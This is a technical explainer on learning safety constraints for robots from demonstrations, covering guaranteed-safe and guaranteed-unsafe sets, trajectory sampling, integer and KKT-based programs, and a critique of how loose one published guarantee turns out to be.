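# Conservative estimates of safety constraints inferred from demonstrations

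## What a constraint learner is given and what "conservative" means

Constraint learning from demonstrations is studied in robotics, control and reinforcement learning. An algorithm, called the learner, infers an unwritten rule from recordings of a person or machine obeying it while completing a task. In a typical example, a person guides a robot arm to carry a cup of coffee along a short path, never tilting the cup beyond some angle. A learner that recovers this angle can apply it to cups that start and end elsewhere.

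People use demonstrations because many such rules are hard to state. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging on a highway, where the safe gap between cars depends on speed, traffic and weather. A robot could also look for the limits by trial and error, but it would sometimes cross them.

A robot will act on the constraint the learner infers, so permitting too much is worse than forbidding too much. An overly strict constraint makes the robot take detours or give up, while an overly loose one lets it cause damage. Researchers therefore want conservative estimates, but they use "conservative" in two senses, and only one of them keeps a robot safe.

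### The forward and the inverse problem

In *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018), the demonstrator solves the forward problem of finding the trajectory $\xi$ (the whole sequence of states and control inputs) with the lowest cost under three conditions.

$$\min_{\xi}\; c_\Pi(\xi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \phi(\xi)\in S,\qquad \bar\phi(\xi)\in\bar S,\qquad \phi_\Pi(\xi)\in S_\Pi$$

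Here $c_\Pi$ is the cost of task $\Pi$, such as path length. The condition with $\bar S$ limits the trajectory to what the robot's dynamics and motors allow, and the condition with $S_\Pi$ fixes the start and the goal. The learner is given both conditions but not the safe set $S$. The map $\phi$ extracts from the trajectory the quantities the rule concerns, such as the orientation of the robot's hand.

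In the inverse problem, the learner is given demonstrations, the cost and the known conditions, and must recover $S$ or, equivalently, its complement $A$, the unsafe set. Costs, starts and goals may differ between demonstrations, but $S$ stays the same, so recovering it is useful for new tasks. The older fields of inverse reinforcement learning and inverse optimal control instead take the constraints as known and recover the cost or reward.

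Later methods have weaker requirements. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2019) needs only a simulator, whereas the 2018 method needed the equations of motion. *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2020) allows the cost function to have unknown parameters. Demonstrations can also be suboptimal if the learner is given a number δ such that the demonstration's cost is at most (1+δ) times that of the best safe solution.

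### When the constraint bounds an average

Reinforcement-learning researchers mostly use a different kind of constraint. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes an agent that moves among states by choosing actions, partly at the mercy of chance, and collects a reward at each step. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds cost functions $c_j$ and thresholds $\epsilon_j$. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, count a policy $\pi$ as safe when, for every $j$,

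$$J_j(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_j(s_t,a_t)\right]\le \epsilon_j ,$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, below 1, gives later steps less weight.

This limits the average cost over many runs and doesn't ban any particular state. Suppose a collision has a cost of 1 and the threshold is 0.1. Ignoring discounting, a policy that collides once in 5% of runs has an expected cost of 0.05 and counts as safe. Liu and colleagues call this a soft constraint. A hard constraint sets the threshold at the lowest possible cost, usually zero. Because costs are never negative, the agent must then avoid every costly state. The learner can therefore classify states as safe or unsafe when the constraint is hard, but has to classify policies when it is soft.

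### Constraint or penalty

One could instead treat the danger as a penalty inside the reward and recover the combined reward with ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. For soft constraints, this approach faces a mathematical obstacle, which the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) illustrates with two states, left and right. Only the first step counts. An agent on the left can stay, which earns nothing, or move right, which earns +1 of the main reward and −1 of a second reward. An agent already on the right earns +1 of both. The constraint is that the second reward must average at least 0.

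Suppose the agent starts on the left three times in four. Always moving gives the second reward an average of −0.5, which breaks the constraint. Never moving satisfies the constraint but earns only 0.25 of the main reward. The best policy moves with probability 1/3, which gives a second reward of exactly 0 and a main reward of 0.5. Suppose we instead merge the two rewards, with weight $\lambda$ on the second. Moving is then worth $1-\lambda$ and staying is worth 0, so an agent will randomise only if $\lambda=1$. But at $\lambda=1$ every policy ties, including the forbidden one that always moves, so the merged reward doesn't enforce the constraint.

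This problem is general, because an MDP with a single reward always has an optimal policy that never randomises, while in some CMDPs every optimal policy must randomise. Lindner and colleagues use this to prove that in some CMDPs, any reward that inverse reinforcement learning could return has unsafe optimal policies. They also prove that when two demonstrators have different known rewards but the same constraint, there may be no single penalty that explains both. According to the abstract of *Reward Is Enough for Convex MDPs*, no reward that depends only on the current state and action can express the goals of a wider class of problems that includes CMDPs.

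With a flat ban on states, randomising gains nothing and this argument lapses. What remains is a problem of transfer. Liu and colleagues describe a route worth 10 through a certain state and a route worth 9 around it, with a demonstrator who always goes around. A ban on the state explains this. So does any penalty larger than 1, say 1.5, since 8.5 is less than 9. Move to a second environment where the detour is worth only 8, and the penalised agent drives straight through the state for 8.5, while the agent with the ban still goes around. The demonstrations showed that the penalty exceeds 1 and gave no hint of how large it would have to be elsewhere. (The example does take for granted that the state is still forbidden in the second environment.)

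Chou and colleagues pointed out in 2018 that a penalty also creates an ambiguity for the learner, which cannot determine whether the demonstrator made a given movement to avoid the penalty or to lower the ordinary cost. They therefore assume the cost is known, so that any behaviour it fails to explain must come from the constraint. A practical advantage of penalties is that recovering one merged reward makes training more stable, though Liu and colleagues, who report this, also find that the result generalises less well.

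### Why so many constraints fit

Safe demonstrations give the learner no examples of constraint violations. Current research still works under this condition; *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (2026), for example, infers collision-avoidance constraints for a simulated quadcopter and swimmer. If the learner knows only that the demonstrated states are safe, then a constraint that forbids nothing fits the data perfectly, and so does one that forbids every state the demonstrator did not visit.

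Chou and colleagues counted the possible unsafe sets in an example from their 2018 paper, a 5×5 grid with a U-shaped obstacle. Before any demonstration there are $2^{25}$, about 33.5 million. The table gives the number still consistent after each of four demonstrations, first using only the fact that the demonstrations were safe, then also using the fact that the demonstrators took shortest safe paths. The second fact implies that any shorter route to the goal must cross an unsafe cell.

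| Demonstrations | Safety alone | Safety and shortest paths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

There are $2^8 = 256$ candidate sets because eight cells remain unvisited and each could be safe or unsafe. Assuming the demonstrations are optimal rules out the most permissive candidates, because some unsafe cell has to account for the detours, but three sets remain. They differ only on two cells, at least one of which is unsafe. No task in this grid has a shorter path that passes through just one of the two, so further demonstrations of the same kind would not show which of them are unsafe.

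Assuming that the demonstrations are optimal does not rule out overly restrictive constraints. Forbidding one more unvisited cell never contradicts a demonstration, so on a grid where any set of cells can be forbidden, the constraint that forbids every unvisited cell always fits the data. Liu and colleagues call this a trivial solution. Some methods still stay close to it. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes an earlier method that draws a region around the expert's states and labels sampled states around its edge as unsafe. A larger body of work instead looks for the smallest constraint that explains the behaviour, which *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) describes as recovering "minimal constraint sets or the least constraining constraints".

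A minimal constraint is a sensible guess and a readable explanation of the detours. But it is a weak basis for safety, because it leaves a cell free whenever blocking that cell is not needed to explain the demonstrations. Blocking may be unneeded only because no demonstrator had a reason to go near the cell. A single fitted constraint, minimal or not, also does not show which parts the evidence requires and which parts the algorithm filled in.

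### Safe, unsafe and undetermined

The alternative is to keep every constraint that fits. Chou and colleagues in 2019 described the candidates by a parameter $\theta$, for example the corner positions of a box, so that each value of $\theta$ gives a safe set $S(\theta)$ and an unsafe set $A(\theta)$. Let $F$ be the set of all values consistent with the demonstrations. Then

$$G_s=\bigcap_{\theta\in F}S(\theta),\qquad G_{\neg s}=\bigcap_{\theta\in F}A(\theta).$$

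$G_s$ is the guaranteed-safe set, the states that every consistent constraint marks as safe. $G_{\neg s}$ is the guaranteed-unsafe set, the states that every consistent constraint marks as unsafe. All other states form the undetermined region, where the consistent constraints disagree. In the 5×5 grid, the counts imply that 17 cells are guaranteed safe (the visited ones), 6 are guaranteed unsafe and 2 are undetermined.

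Chou and colleagues (2020) prove in a few lines that every state in $G_s$ is safe and every state in $G_{\neg s}$ is unsafe. The demonstrations came from the true parameter $\theta^*$, so $\theta^*$ is consistent with them and belongs to $F$. A state in $G_s$ is safe under every member of $F$, including $\theta^*$, so it is actually safe. The same argument covers $G_{\neg s}$. The guarantee requires $\theta^*$ to be in $F$, and it fails if the real constraint has a shape outside the assumed family or if the demonstrator did not behave as the learner assumes. Adding extra candidates to $F$ does not break the guarantee, because it can only shrink the two certified sets.

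### The two meanings of "conservative"

In 2018, Chou and colleagues used "conservative estimate of the unsafe set" to mean $G_{\neg s}$, the intersection of all the consistent unsafe sets. Under their assumptions, this intersection lies inside the true unsafe set. The estimate is conservative about labeling states unsafe, so it errs by marking too few of them. In everyday speech, a conservative map of a minefield errs the other way, by marking too much ground as mined.

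A planner that avoids only $G_{\neg s}$ therefore has no safety guarantee, because it may enter the undetermined region, part of which can be forbidden. That forbidden part was large in the 2018 experiments. With path length as the cost, the certified set could not include the parts of a U-shaped obstacle near its long straight edges, since no shorter path between any start and goal has just one state there. A robot that treated all uncertified states as safe could have driven into those parts.

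Safe planning needs an inner approximation of the safe set, meaning an estimate wholly contained in it, such as $G_s$. Chou and colleagues (in the 2020 paper) use "conservative" for inner approximations of both the safe set and the unsafe set. If every state of a plan lies in the estimated safe set, the plan is guaranteed safe. If that set is too small for the planner to find any route, the planner can instead avoid the estimated unsafe set, but the plan is then only "not definitely unsafe". Lindner and colleagues use "conservative safe set" in the protective sense for a set of policies, the convex hull of the demonstrated ones.

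An example on a line shows the difference. The states run from 0 to 10, and every state beyond an unknown limit $\theta$ is forbidden. The agent starts at 0, and its goal is to get as close to 10 as it can. The demonstration stops at 6.

| What the learner assumes | Consistent $\theta$ | Guaranteed safe | Undetermined | Guaranteed unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The demonstration is safe | 6 to 10 | 0 to 6 | beyond 6, up to 10 | none |
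| It is safe and stops within 0.5 of the limit | 6 to 6.5 | 0 to 6 | beyond 6, up to 6.5 | beyond 6.5 |

A planner that stays in the guaranteed-safe set stops at 6 in both rows. A planner that only avoids the guaranteed-unsafe set goes to 10 in the top row, where that set is empty, and to 6.5 in the bottom row. If the true limit is 6.2, the second planner breaks the rule in both rows.

The figure of 0.5 is a simple suboptimality bound, and an error in it does limited harm in this example. If the demonstrator was more cautious than the learner believed and the true limit is 7, the learner wrongly certifies the stretch from 6.5 to 7 as unsafe. It then cannot use that stretch, but 0 to 6 is still safe.

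More depends on the assumption that the constraint is a single limit. If any set of points on the line could be forbidden, the stop at 6 shows only that some forbidden point lies between 6 and 6.5. The states from 6.5 to 10 are then undetermined again, because an agent that cannot pass that point would never reach them, whether or not they are forbidden.

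## Inferring forbidden states from cheaper paths not taken

On the line from 0 to 10, the stop at 6 was evidence of a limit only because the agent wanted to go further. Chou and colleagues (2018) apply the same reasoning to whole trajectories. If a demonstration is optimal, no safe trajectory for the same task has a lower cost. Any lower-cost trajectory that the robot could physically follow from the same start to the same goal must therefore break the unknown constraint, or the demonstrator would have taken it. This gives the learner examples of violations without anyone having to commit one.

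For a demonstration $\xi^*$ with cost $c(\xi^*)$, the set of inferred violations is

$$\mathcal{T}_A^{\xi^*}=\{\xi \;:\; c(\xi)<c(\xi^*),\ \xi \text{ obeys the dynamics, the control limits, the start and the goal}\}.$$

The inference assumes that demonstrations are globally optimal. If a driver goes left around a building when a permitted route around the right is shorter, the learner will wrongly infer that something forbidden lies on the right. Errors in the known constraints can also cause false inferences. If the robot's motors are weaker than the learner assumes, the robot could never have followed some of the lower-cost trajectories, so their absence from the demonstrations isn't evidence that they are forbidden. Near-optimal demonstrations are less of a problem, provided the learner has a suboptimality bound δ. It then keeps only the trajectories that cost less than $c(\xi^*)/(1+\delta)$,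 which leaves fewer to learn from.

### Sampling the cheaper trajectories

There are usually infinitely many lower-cost trajectories, so the learner samples them. It treats each trajectory as a point in a space with one coordinate for every number in the trajectory. For example, a path of 20 positions in the plane, with two control inputs between consecutive positions, is a point with 78 coordinates.

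Chou and colleagues sample $\mathcal{T}_A^{\xi^*}$ with a standard technique called hit-and-run sampling. The sampler starts at the demonstration, picks a random direction, and jumps to a random point on the part of the line in that direction that lies inside the set. It then repeats this from the new point. After enough jumps, the samples are spread evenly over the set. The hard step is finding where the line leaves the set, and its difficulty depends on the system.

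The easiest case has linear dynamics, $x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t$, and a quadratic cost, $c(\xi)=\xi^\top V\xi$ for some matrix $V$. The trajectories below a given cost then form an ellipsoid, and the two ends of the line segment are the roots of a quadratic equation. One complication is that most points in this space are not real trajectories, because their states do not follow from their controls. Chou and colleagues therefore build a matrix $D_1$ that leaves the start and the controls alone and recomputes every later state from the state and control before it. For a trajectory of $T$ states, applying $D_1$ a total of $T-1$ times turns any list of numbers into a trajectory the system can follow. Putting this correction inside the cost gives another ellipsoid,

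$$\xi^\top (D_1^{T-1})^\top V D_1^{T-1}\,\xi\;\le\;\xi^{*\top}V\xi^*,$$

which the sampler can handle in the same way. It throws away samples whose controls exceed the limits. A very heavy penalty for missing the goal keeps the endpoints where they should be.

If the cost is convex but not quadratic, the line still crosses the set in one piece, and a numerical root-finder locates the ends. In all other cases, including cars and other nonlinear systems, the line may cross the set in several pieces. The sampler then draws a step length from some range and checks whether the result is feasible and has a lower cost than the demonstration. If not, the sampler shrinks the range to end at the failed step length and draws again. This also covers the set evenly in the limit, but more slowly. It is slowest when the dynamics are so restrictive that the set is thin, because the sampler can then take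 only tiny steps.

Incomplete sampling does not endanger the guarantee. Missing a cheaper trajectory leaves one fewer condition on the candidates, so more of them survive and the certified sets shrink. The tolerance at the goal is slightly more of a concern. In the experiments with nonlinear dynamics, a sampled trajectory may end up to 0.001 away from the goal. A trajectory that follows the demonstration and stops just short of the goal is cheaper but also safe, so the method could wrongly infer that it enters a forbidden state.

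### Finding the state that broke the rule

Knowing that a long trajectory is unsafe reveals very little about which states are forbidden. If a trajectory has $T$ states and the first and last are safe, at least one of the $T-2$ states between them is forbidden, but it could be any of them. A space with $G$ cells has $2^G$ possible unsafe sets, and this trajectory rules out only those that leave all the intermediate states free. There are at most $2^{G-T+2}$ of these, or one in $2^{T-2}$ of all possible sets. For a trajectory of 12 states, that is about one in a thousand.

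To identify a forbidden state, we can compare the demonstration with a cheaper trajectory that differs from it at only one state. That state must be forbidden, because the demonstration has already shown the others to be safe. One such comparison can rule out half of all the candidate constraints.

One such change can reveal a sizeable unsafe region. Suppose a robot must go from (0, 0) to (2, 0) in exactly two steps, neither longer than 1.5, and its cost is the sum of the squared step lengths. The demonstrator goes through (1, 1), at a cost of 2 + 2 = 4. Going through another point $(a,b)$ would cost $2(a-1)^2+2b^2+2$, which is below 4 whenever $(a,b)$ is within a distance of 1 from (1, 0). Every point in that disc that the robot can reach in one step, and from which it can reach the goal in one more, is therefore forbidden.

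Many systems cannot change one state of a trajectory without changing others. A car that leaves its path, for example, needs some time to rejoin it. The learner therefore resamples a short stretch of the trajectory and keeps the rest fixed, which narrows the violation down to a few states. For most costs, it can sample the stretch separately, in a space with far fewer dimensions. This requires that lowering the cost of one part always lowers the cost of the whole, as it does for path length, travel time and other costs that add up over steps. A cost such as the length of the longest step does not qualify, because improving one part of the trajectory may leave that length unchanged.

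### The integer program

To combine the evidence, Chou and colleagues divide the constraint space into cells $z_1,\dots,z_G$ and give each an unknown value $O(z_i)$, equal to 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe. The learner then looks for values that satisfy

$$\sum_{z_i\in\text{demonstration } j}O(z_i)=0\ \text{ for every } j,\qquad \sum_{z_i\in\text{cheaper trajectory } k}O(z_i)\ge 1\ \text{ for every } k.$$

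The left-hand condition means that a demonstration passes through no unsafe cell, and the right-hand condition means that each cheaper trajectory passes through at least one. Integer programming software, which optimises over whole numbers, can search for a solution.

The cells can also represent ranges of a quantity other than position, such as slope. In one experiment, Chou and colleagues had a simulated vehicle cross hilly ground without driving on any slope of 0.05 or steeper. They divided the range of slopes, from 0 to 0.15, into intervals of 0.005, and the method recovered the limit exactly from one demonstration. A single dimension is the favourable case, however, because the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With 20 divisions per dimension, a two-dimensional space has 400 cells and a six-dimensional one has 64 million. Chou and colleagues call this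 growth the method's largest shortcoming, and their later methods avoid it by assuming that the constraint has a known shape.

The learner can find the guaranteed-unsafe set by testing each cell separately, since listing every solution of the program is impractical for a grid of realistic size. For each cell, it adds the condition $O(z_i)=0$, which forces the cell to be safe, and checks whether the program still has a solution. If it has none, every consistent constraint marks the cell as unsafe, so the learner can certify it as unsafe. This takes at most $G$ solver runs, which can proceed in parallel, and the learner can skip cells that a demonstration has visited.

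The test can also be run in reverse, by assuming that a cell is unsafe and checking whether this contradicts the data. For an unvisited cell it never does, so the reverse test cannot show that any new cell is safe. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2019) note in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations with Grid and Parametric Representations*, the journal version of this work, that on a grid only visited cells can be guaranteed safe. Sampling cheaper trajectories therefore enlarges only the guaranteed-unsafe set, and a planner that needs to stay inside a safe region still has only the cells that the demonstrators passed through.

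### The 5×5 grid, step by step

The 5×5 grid with the U-shaped obstacle is small enough that Chou and colleagues could list every cheaper path instead of sampling. Paths may run diagonally, and a path's cost is its length. The table repeats the counts of consistent unsafe sets and adds the number of cells the demonstrations had visited by each stage. That number follows from the count based on the demonstrations' safety alone, which is 2 raised to the number of unvisited cells.

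| Demonstrations | Cells visited | Consistent sets, safety alone | Consistent sets, with cheaper paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 33,554,432 | 33,554,432 |
| 1 | 7 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 13 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 15 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 17 | 256 | 3 |

The last two demonstrations reduced the number of consistent sets from 48 to 3 by showing that four more cells were safe, but they did not help locate the obstacle. Together they visited four new cells. Marking any combination of those cells as unsafe in any of the three remaining sets cannot violate the "at least 1" conditions from the first two demonstrations, so all $3\times 2^4=48$ resulting sets were consistent at that stage. The table gives exactly 48, so there were no others. The learner could therefore certify the same six unsafe cells after two demonstrations as after four.

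Call the two undetermined cells $a$ and $b$. No cheaper path isolates either one, so the learner knows only that at least one of them is unsafe, or $O(a)+O(b)\ge 1$. If the learner forces $a$ to be safe, the solver can still find a solution by making $b$ unsafe, and vice versa. The learner therefore cannot certify either cell as unsafe.

### When the certified cells really are unsafe

The guarantee in the previous section requires the true constraint to be among the candidates. A grid violates this requirement when an obstacle's edge cuts through a cell, because no assignment of zeros and ones to the cells describes such an obstacle.

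According to the 2018 paper, if a system moves in discrete steps, the certified set lies inside the true unsafe set when the obstacle's thickness is at least $\Delta x$, the furthest the system can move in one step. An obstacle has thickness $d$ if moving straight inwards from any point on its boundary keeps you inside it for any distance up to $d$. The paper's reasoning is that the method only certifies states within $\Delta x$ of the boundary. But a thick obstacle can still have an edge that runs through the middle of a cell, and certifying that cell as unsafe would include safe states.

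In the journal version, Chou and colleagues replace thickness with grid alignment, the assumption that no cell contains both safe and unsafe states. In the proof, every cheaper trajectory has at least one unsafe state, and alignment means the whole cell around that state is unsafe, so the true constraint satisfies every condition in the program. If the grid is not aligned, they say, the certified cells still lie within a distance $R^*$ of the true unsafe set, where $R^*$ is the radius of the smallest ball containing the largest cell. For square cells 0.1 wide, $R^*$ is about 0.07.

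That allowance may be too small. Suppose an obstacle's edge divides a cell, and a demonstration crosses the safe part. The program then treats the whole cell as safe. If a lower-cost trajectory breaks the constraint only in the unsafe part of that cell, the program has to mark some other cell on that trajectory as unsafe, and that cell could be far from the obstacle. The proof does not cover this case. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment can force safe states to count as unsafe, and that the program may then have no solution. They address this by deleting a lower-cost trajectory when a later demonstration contradicts it.

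When motion is continuous, the program can attribute a violation to a safe cell, because it uses only a list of points along each trajectory. The trajectory may break the constraint between two of these points, in a cell where no point was recorded. Chou and colleagues rule this out with a time-sampling assumption, which requires at least one recorded point in every cell that a trajectory passes through. If the grid is aligned and this assumption holds, every certified cell is unsafe.

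If only the alignment holds, the 2018 paper proves something weaker. The true violation lies somewhere on the same stretch of trajectory as the cell that took the blame, so the two cannot be further apart than the system can travel in that time. For a stretch lasting from time $a^*$ to time $b^*$, chosen as the one with the largest bound, this distance is at most

$$f_{\Delta x}([a^*,b^*])=\sup\|f(x,u,t)\|\,(b^*-a^*),$$

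where $f$ gives the rate at which the state changes. The certified set then lies inside a padded unsafe set, which consists of the true one and everything within this distance outside its boundary.

### The three experiments and what the padding covers

Chou and colleagues tested the method on three simulated systems. In the single integrator, the control input is the next movement in the plane, and the obstacle was U-shaped. The double integrator's state consists of positions and velocities, and its control input is acceleration. It had to avoid two obstacles. The third system, a Dubins car, is a standard simplified car model that drives forward at constant speed and has a minimum turning radius. Its demonstrations minimised travel time.

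| System | Cell width | Demonstrations | Cheaper trajectories sampled | Sampling time | Time to recover the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single integrator | 0.1 | 11 | 300,000 | 11.5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Double integrator | 0.25 | 5 | 150,000 | 4.5 minutes | 4.5 minutes |
| Dubins car | 0.5 | 15 | 10,000 | 2 hours | 4 minutes |

The two integrators move in discrete steps, and the constraint applies only to their recorded positions. Straight lines between those positions sometimes cut through the obstacle, but the demonstrations are still safe by the paper's definition. A physical robot that followed those lines would hit the obstacle.

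The car moves continuously, and the experiments did not enforce the time-sampling assumption, so the padded guarantee applies. The car's state is its position and heading, with $\dot{x}=(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ u)$ and $|u|\le 1$. Its speed across the plane is $\sqrt{\cos^2\theta+\sin^2\theta}=1$, and the longest trajectory lasted 14.1 seconds, so the padding is 14.1 units. (If the turning rate counts towards the norm, the maximum is $\sqrt2$ and the padding is 19.9.) The map in the paper's plots is 8 units by 8, or 11.3 from corner to corner, so every cell lies within 14.1 of the obstacle, wherever the obstacle is. The theorem would therefore hold even if every certified cell were safe, which makes the guarantee vacuous in this experiment.

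Other versions of the theorem have much the same problem. A different text of Chou and colleagues' 2018 paper uses the longest gap between recorded points instead of the whole trajectory, which gives a padding of 3 × 4.53, about 13.6, before any allowance for the grid. The journal version uses the largest distance between two points on the same sampled stretch, which reduces the padding to 8.2 with the grid included. That still covers the entire map unless the obstacle is close to a corner.

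The mistakes that did occur were much smaller than the theorem allows. The method wrongly certified a few cells to the upper left of the obstacle as unsafe, because some lower-cost trajectories passed through those unvisited cells on their way into the obstacle. Chou and colleagues report that such errors disappear as more demonstrations contradict them. They could see the errors because they had drawn the obstacle themselves, but someone using the method to infer an unknown constraint could not check for them this way. It is better to satisfy the time-sampling assumption. According to Chou and colleagues, this is straightforward when the cells are large enough, and it restores the full guarantee on an aligned grid.

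### Filling the gaps with a prior

Even where the guarantee holds, the certified cells cover much less than the true obstacle, as the uncertified stretches along the long edges of the U showed. To get a fuller picture, Chou and colleagues add a prior, a preference among the consistent candidates. They assume that neighbouring cells tend to be alike, and look for the solution with the lowest value of

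$$E=\sum_{i=1}^{G}\ \sum_{z_j\in N(z_i)}\big(O(z_i)-O(z_j)\big)^2,$$

where $N(z_i)$ contains the four neighbours of cell $z_i$. The conditions from the demonstrations and the cheaper trajectories stay in force. A variant lets $O$ take any value between 0 and 1, which one can read as the probability that the cell is unsafe.

This helped a good deal. For the single integrator, the smoothest yes-or-no solution matched the U-shaped obstacle exactly, and for the car the reported error was close to zero. A low reported error can still mean many wrong cells, though. Chou and colleagues call it a mean squared error, but they take the square root of the summed squared errors and then divide by the number of cells. On the car's 256-cell map, 25 wrong cells, about a tenth of the map, would give an error of only 0.02. Recordings of people steering a simulated car produced the largest error of any experiment.

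The prior also removes the guarantee, as Chou and colleagues state, because minimising $E$ returns only one of the consistent candidates. The method recovered the U-shape correctly because the real obstacles in these tests were solid blocks, which the prior favours. The smoothest solution would mark a narrow forbidden strip as free if no demonstrator had reason to cross it.

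## Certifying states across every constraint that fits the demonstrations

On a grid where any set of cells could be forbidden, a learner can't use evidence about one cell to infer whether another is safe. It can infer much more if it knows the general shape of the constraint. In 2019, Chou and colleagues described the constraint by a function $g(x,\theta)$ whose form the learner knows and whose parameters $\theta$ it has to find. A state $x$ is safe when $g(x,\theta)\le 0$ and unsafe when $g(x,\theta)>0$ (this is the 2020 paper's convention; the 2019 paper reverses the signs). For a rectangular obstacle in the plane, $\theta$ consists of the positions of the four edges.

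### How a known shape extends the evidence

Suppose the only obstacle is known to be a single box with sides parallel to the axes. Comparisons with trajectories that score better on the task objective have shown that the points (1, 1) and (3, 2) are forbidden. Any such box that contains both points also contains the rectangle with those points as opposite corners, so the learner can certify the whole rectangle as unsafe.

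Suppose a demonstration passed through (5, 1.5). If the box covered the rectangle and reached any point with a horizontal coordinate of 5 or more, it would also cover (5, 1.5), which is safe. The learner can therefore certify all points that far right as safe, including those far above and below any demonstration. On a grid, the same three points would have shown whether only three cells were safe.

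Sometimes the safe set is the one with the simple shape. Limits on tilt or speed, for example, confine the robot to a box of permitted values. If demonstrations show the hand tilted by −3 degrees and by 4 degrees, every angle in between is safe too. If the safe set is known only to be convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the learner can certify the convex hull of the demonstrated states, which is the smallest convex set that contains them.

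Knowing the shape also keeps the problem small. A six-dimensional box has only 12 parameters, compared with 64 million cells for the six-dimensional grid in the previous section.

### The parametric integer program

The 2019 method samples lower-cost trajectories as before, then searches for a $\theta$ under which every state on every demonstration is safe and every sampled trajectory contains at least one unsafe state.

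The difficulty lies in the words "at least one", which an ordinary system of linear inequalities cannot express. They come up twice for a box-shaped obstacle. A safe state has to lie beyond at least one face of the box, and a cheaper trajectory has to have at least one state inside it. The program handles both with switches, variables that are either 0 or 1, and a large constant $M$. Take a face at horizontal position $r$, the right edge of the box. The condition that a state with coordinate $x$ lies beyond it becomes

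$$x \ge r - M(1-b).$$

If the switch $b$ is 1, the state must lie beyond the edge, while if $b$ is 0, the right-hand side is so far below $r$ that the condition holds for any state. Requiring the switches for the box's faces to add up to at least 1 keeps the state outside the box. Similar switches pick out an unsafe state on each lower-cost trajectory. The same method works for polytopes (shapes bounded by flat faces) and unions of them. For curved convex shapes, Chou and colleagues suggest a different kind of solver that combines logic with convex optimisation. *DEMONSTRATE* (2025), a method for controlling robots from language instructions, uses that approach for a program of the same form.

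In one test, Chou and colleagues limited the position and orientation of a simulated robot arm's hand, so the safe set was a six-dimensional box. From seven optimal demonstrations, the method recovered the limits almost exactly, and every state it certified had the correct label. Sampling took 12.5 minutes, and solving the program took about 2 seconds. In another test, the arm pushed a block that had to stay out of a rectangular region, and the learner had only a simulator. The arm has so little control over the block that the method could not replace just a short stretch of its path, so each lower-cost trajectory was long and gave only vague evidence. Two demonstrations were still enough when the method assumed a box shape. Sampling the lower-cost trajectories took two hours per demonstration.

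A neural network trained on the same trajectories was less accurate on the arm, and its accuracy rose and fell as demonstrations were added. Chou and colleagues attribute this to the network learning one constraint that roughly fits the demonstrations, whereas their method accounts for all the constraints that fit exactly.

### Optimality without sampling

Sampling is slow when the dynamics are complicated, and the number of switches grows with the number of sampled trajectories. Chou and colleagues' 2020 method needs no samples. It uses the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, which are equations and inequalities that hold at any locally optimal solution of a constrained problem if the constraints are regular enough. A trajectory is locally optimal if no small permitted change lowers its cost. A driver who goes left around a building when the permitted route on the right is shorter therefore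 no longer misleads the learner. However, because the method assumes less about the demonstrator, it can certify fewer states.

An example on the line from 0 to 10 shows how the four conditions work. Let the cost be $(10-x)^2$, which falls as the agent approaches 10, and let the unknown constraint be $x\le\theta$. The demonstration stops at 6.

*Primal feasibility* requires the demonstration to obey the constraint, so $6\le\theta$.

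*Stationarity* requires the cost and the constraints to balance. At 6, the cost has a slope of −8, so moving right would lower it. The constraint blocks that move with a strength $\lambda$, called its Lagrange multiplier. Balance requires $-8+\lambda=0$, so $\lambda=8$.

*Nonnegativity* requires $\lambda\ge 0$, because a limit on the right can hold the agent back but cannot pull it forwards.

*Complementary slackness* requires $\lambda(6-\theta)=0$, so the multiplier $\lambda$ can be nonzero only where the trajectory touches the constraint. Since $\lambda$ is 8, the limit $\theta$ must be 6.

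This one demonstration determines the constraint without using any lower-cost trajectories. A demonstration can do this only if the constraint keeps it from reaching a lower cost. If this one had ended at 10 instead, the slope of the cost would have been 0, so $\lambda$ would also have been 0, and every limit from 10 upwards would have remained possible.

A real trajectory has many states, and the dynamics tie them together. Stationarity then requires

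$$\nabla c(\xi)+\lambda_k^\top\nabla g_k(\xi)+\lambda^\top\nabla g(\xi,\theta)+\nu^\top\nabla h_k(\xi)=0,$$

where $g_k$ stands for the known limits, such as those of the motors, and $h_k$ for the dynamics, the start and the goal. The multipliers $\nu$ can have either sign, because an equation can push in both directions. The learner looks for values of $\theta$, $\lambda_k$, $\lambda$ and $\nu$ that satisfy all the conditions for every demonstration at once.

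### Writing the conditions as a mixed-integer program

A mixed-integer program has both continuous and whole-number unknowns. Here, the whole-number unknowns are the switches. For an obstacle made of boxes, Chou and colleagues encode the four conditions as follows.

| Condition | Encoding |
|---|---|
| Primal feasibility | Each state lies beyond at least one face of each box, using one switch per face and the constant $M$ |
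| Nonnegativity | $\lambda\ge0$ and $\lambda_k\ge0$, which are already linear |
| Complementary slackness | $\lambda\le Mz_1$ and $d\le Mz_2$, where $d$ is the distance from the state to the face; at most one of the switches $z_1$ and $z_2$ may be 1 |
| Stationarity | The sum of all the forces is zero; a switch $q$ selects the faces that contribute |

In the third row, whichever switch is 0 forces the quantity beside it to be 0, so either the face exerts no force or the state touches it. The program enforces this for at least one face of each box, marked by $q=1$, and leaves the other faces out of the balance.

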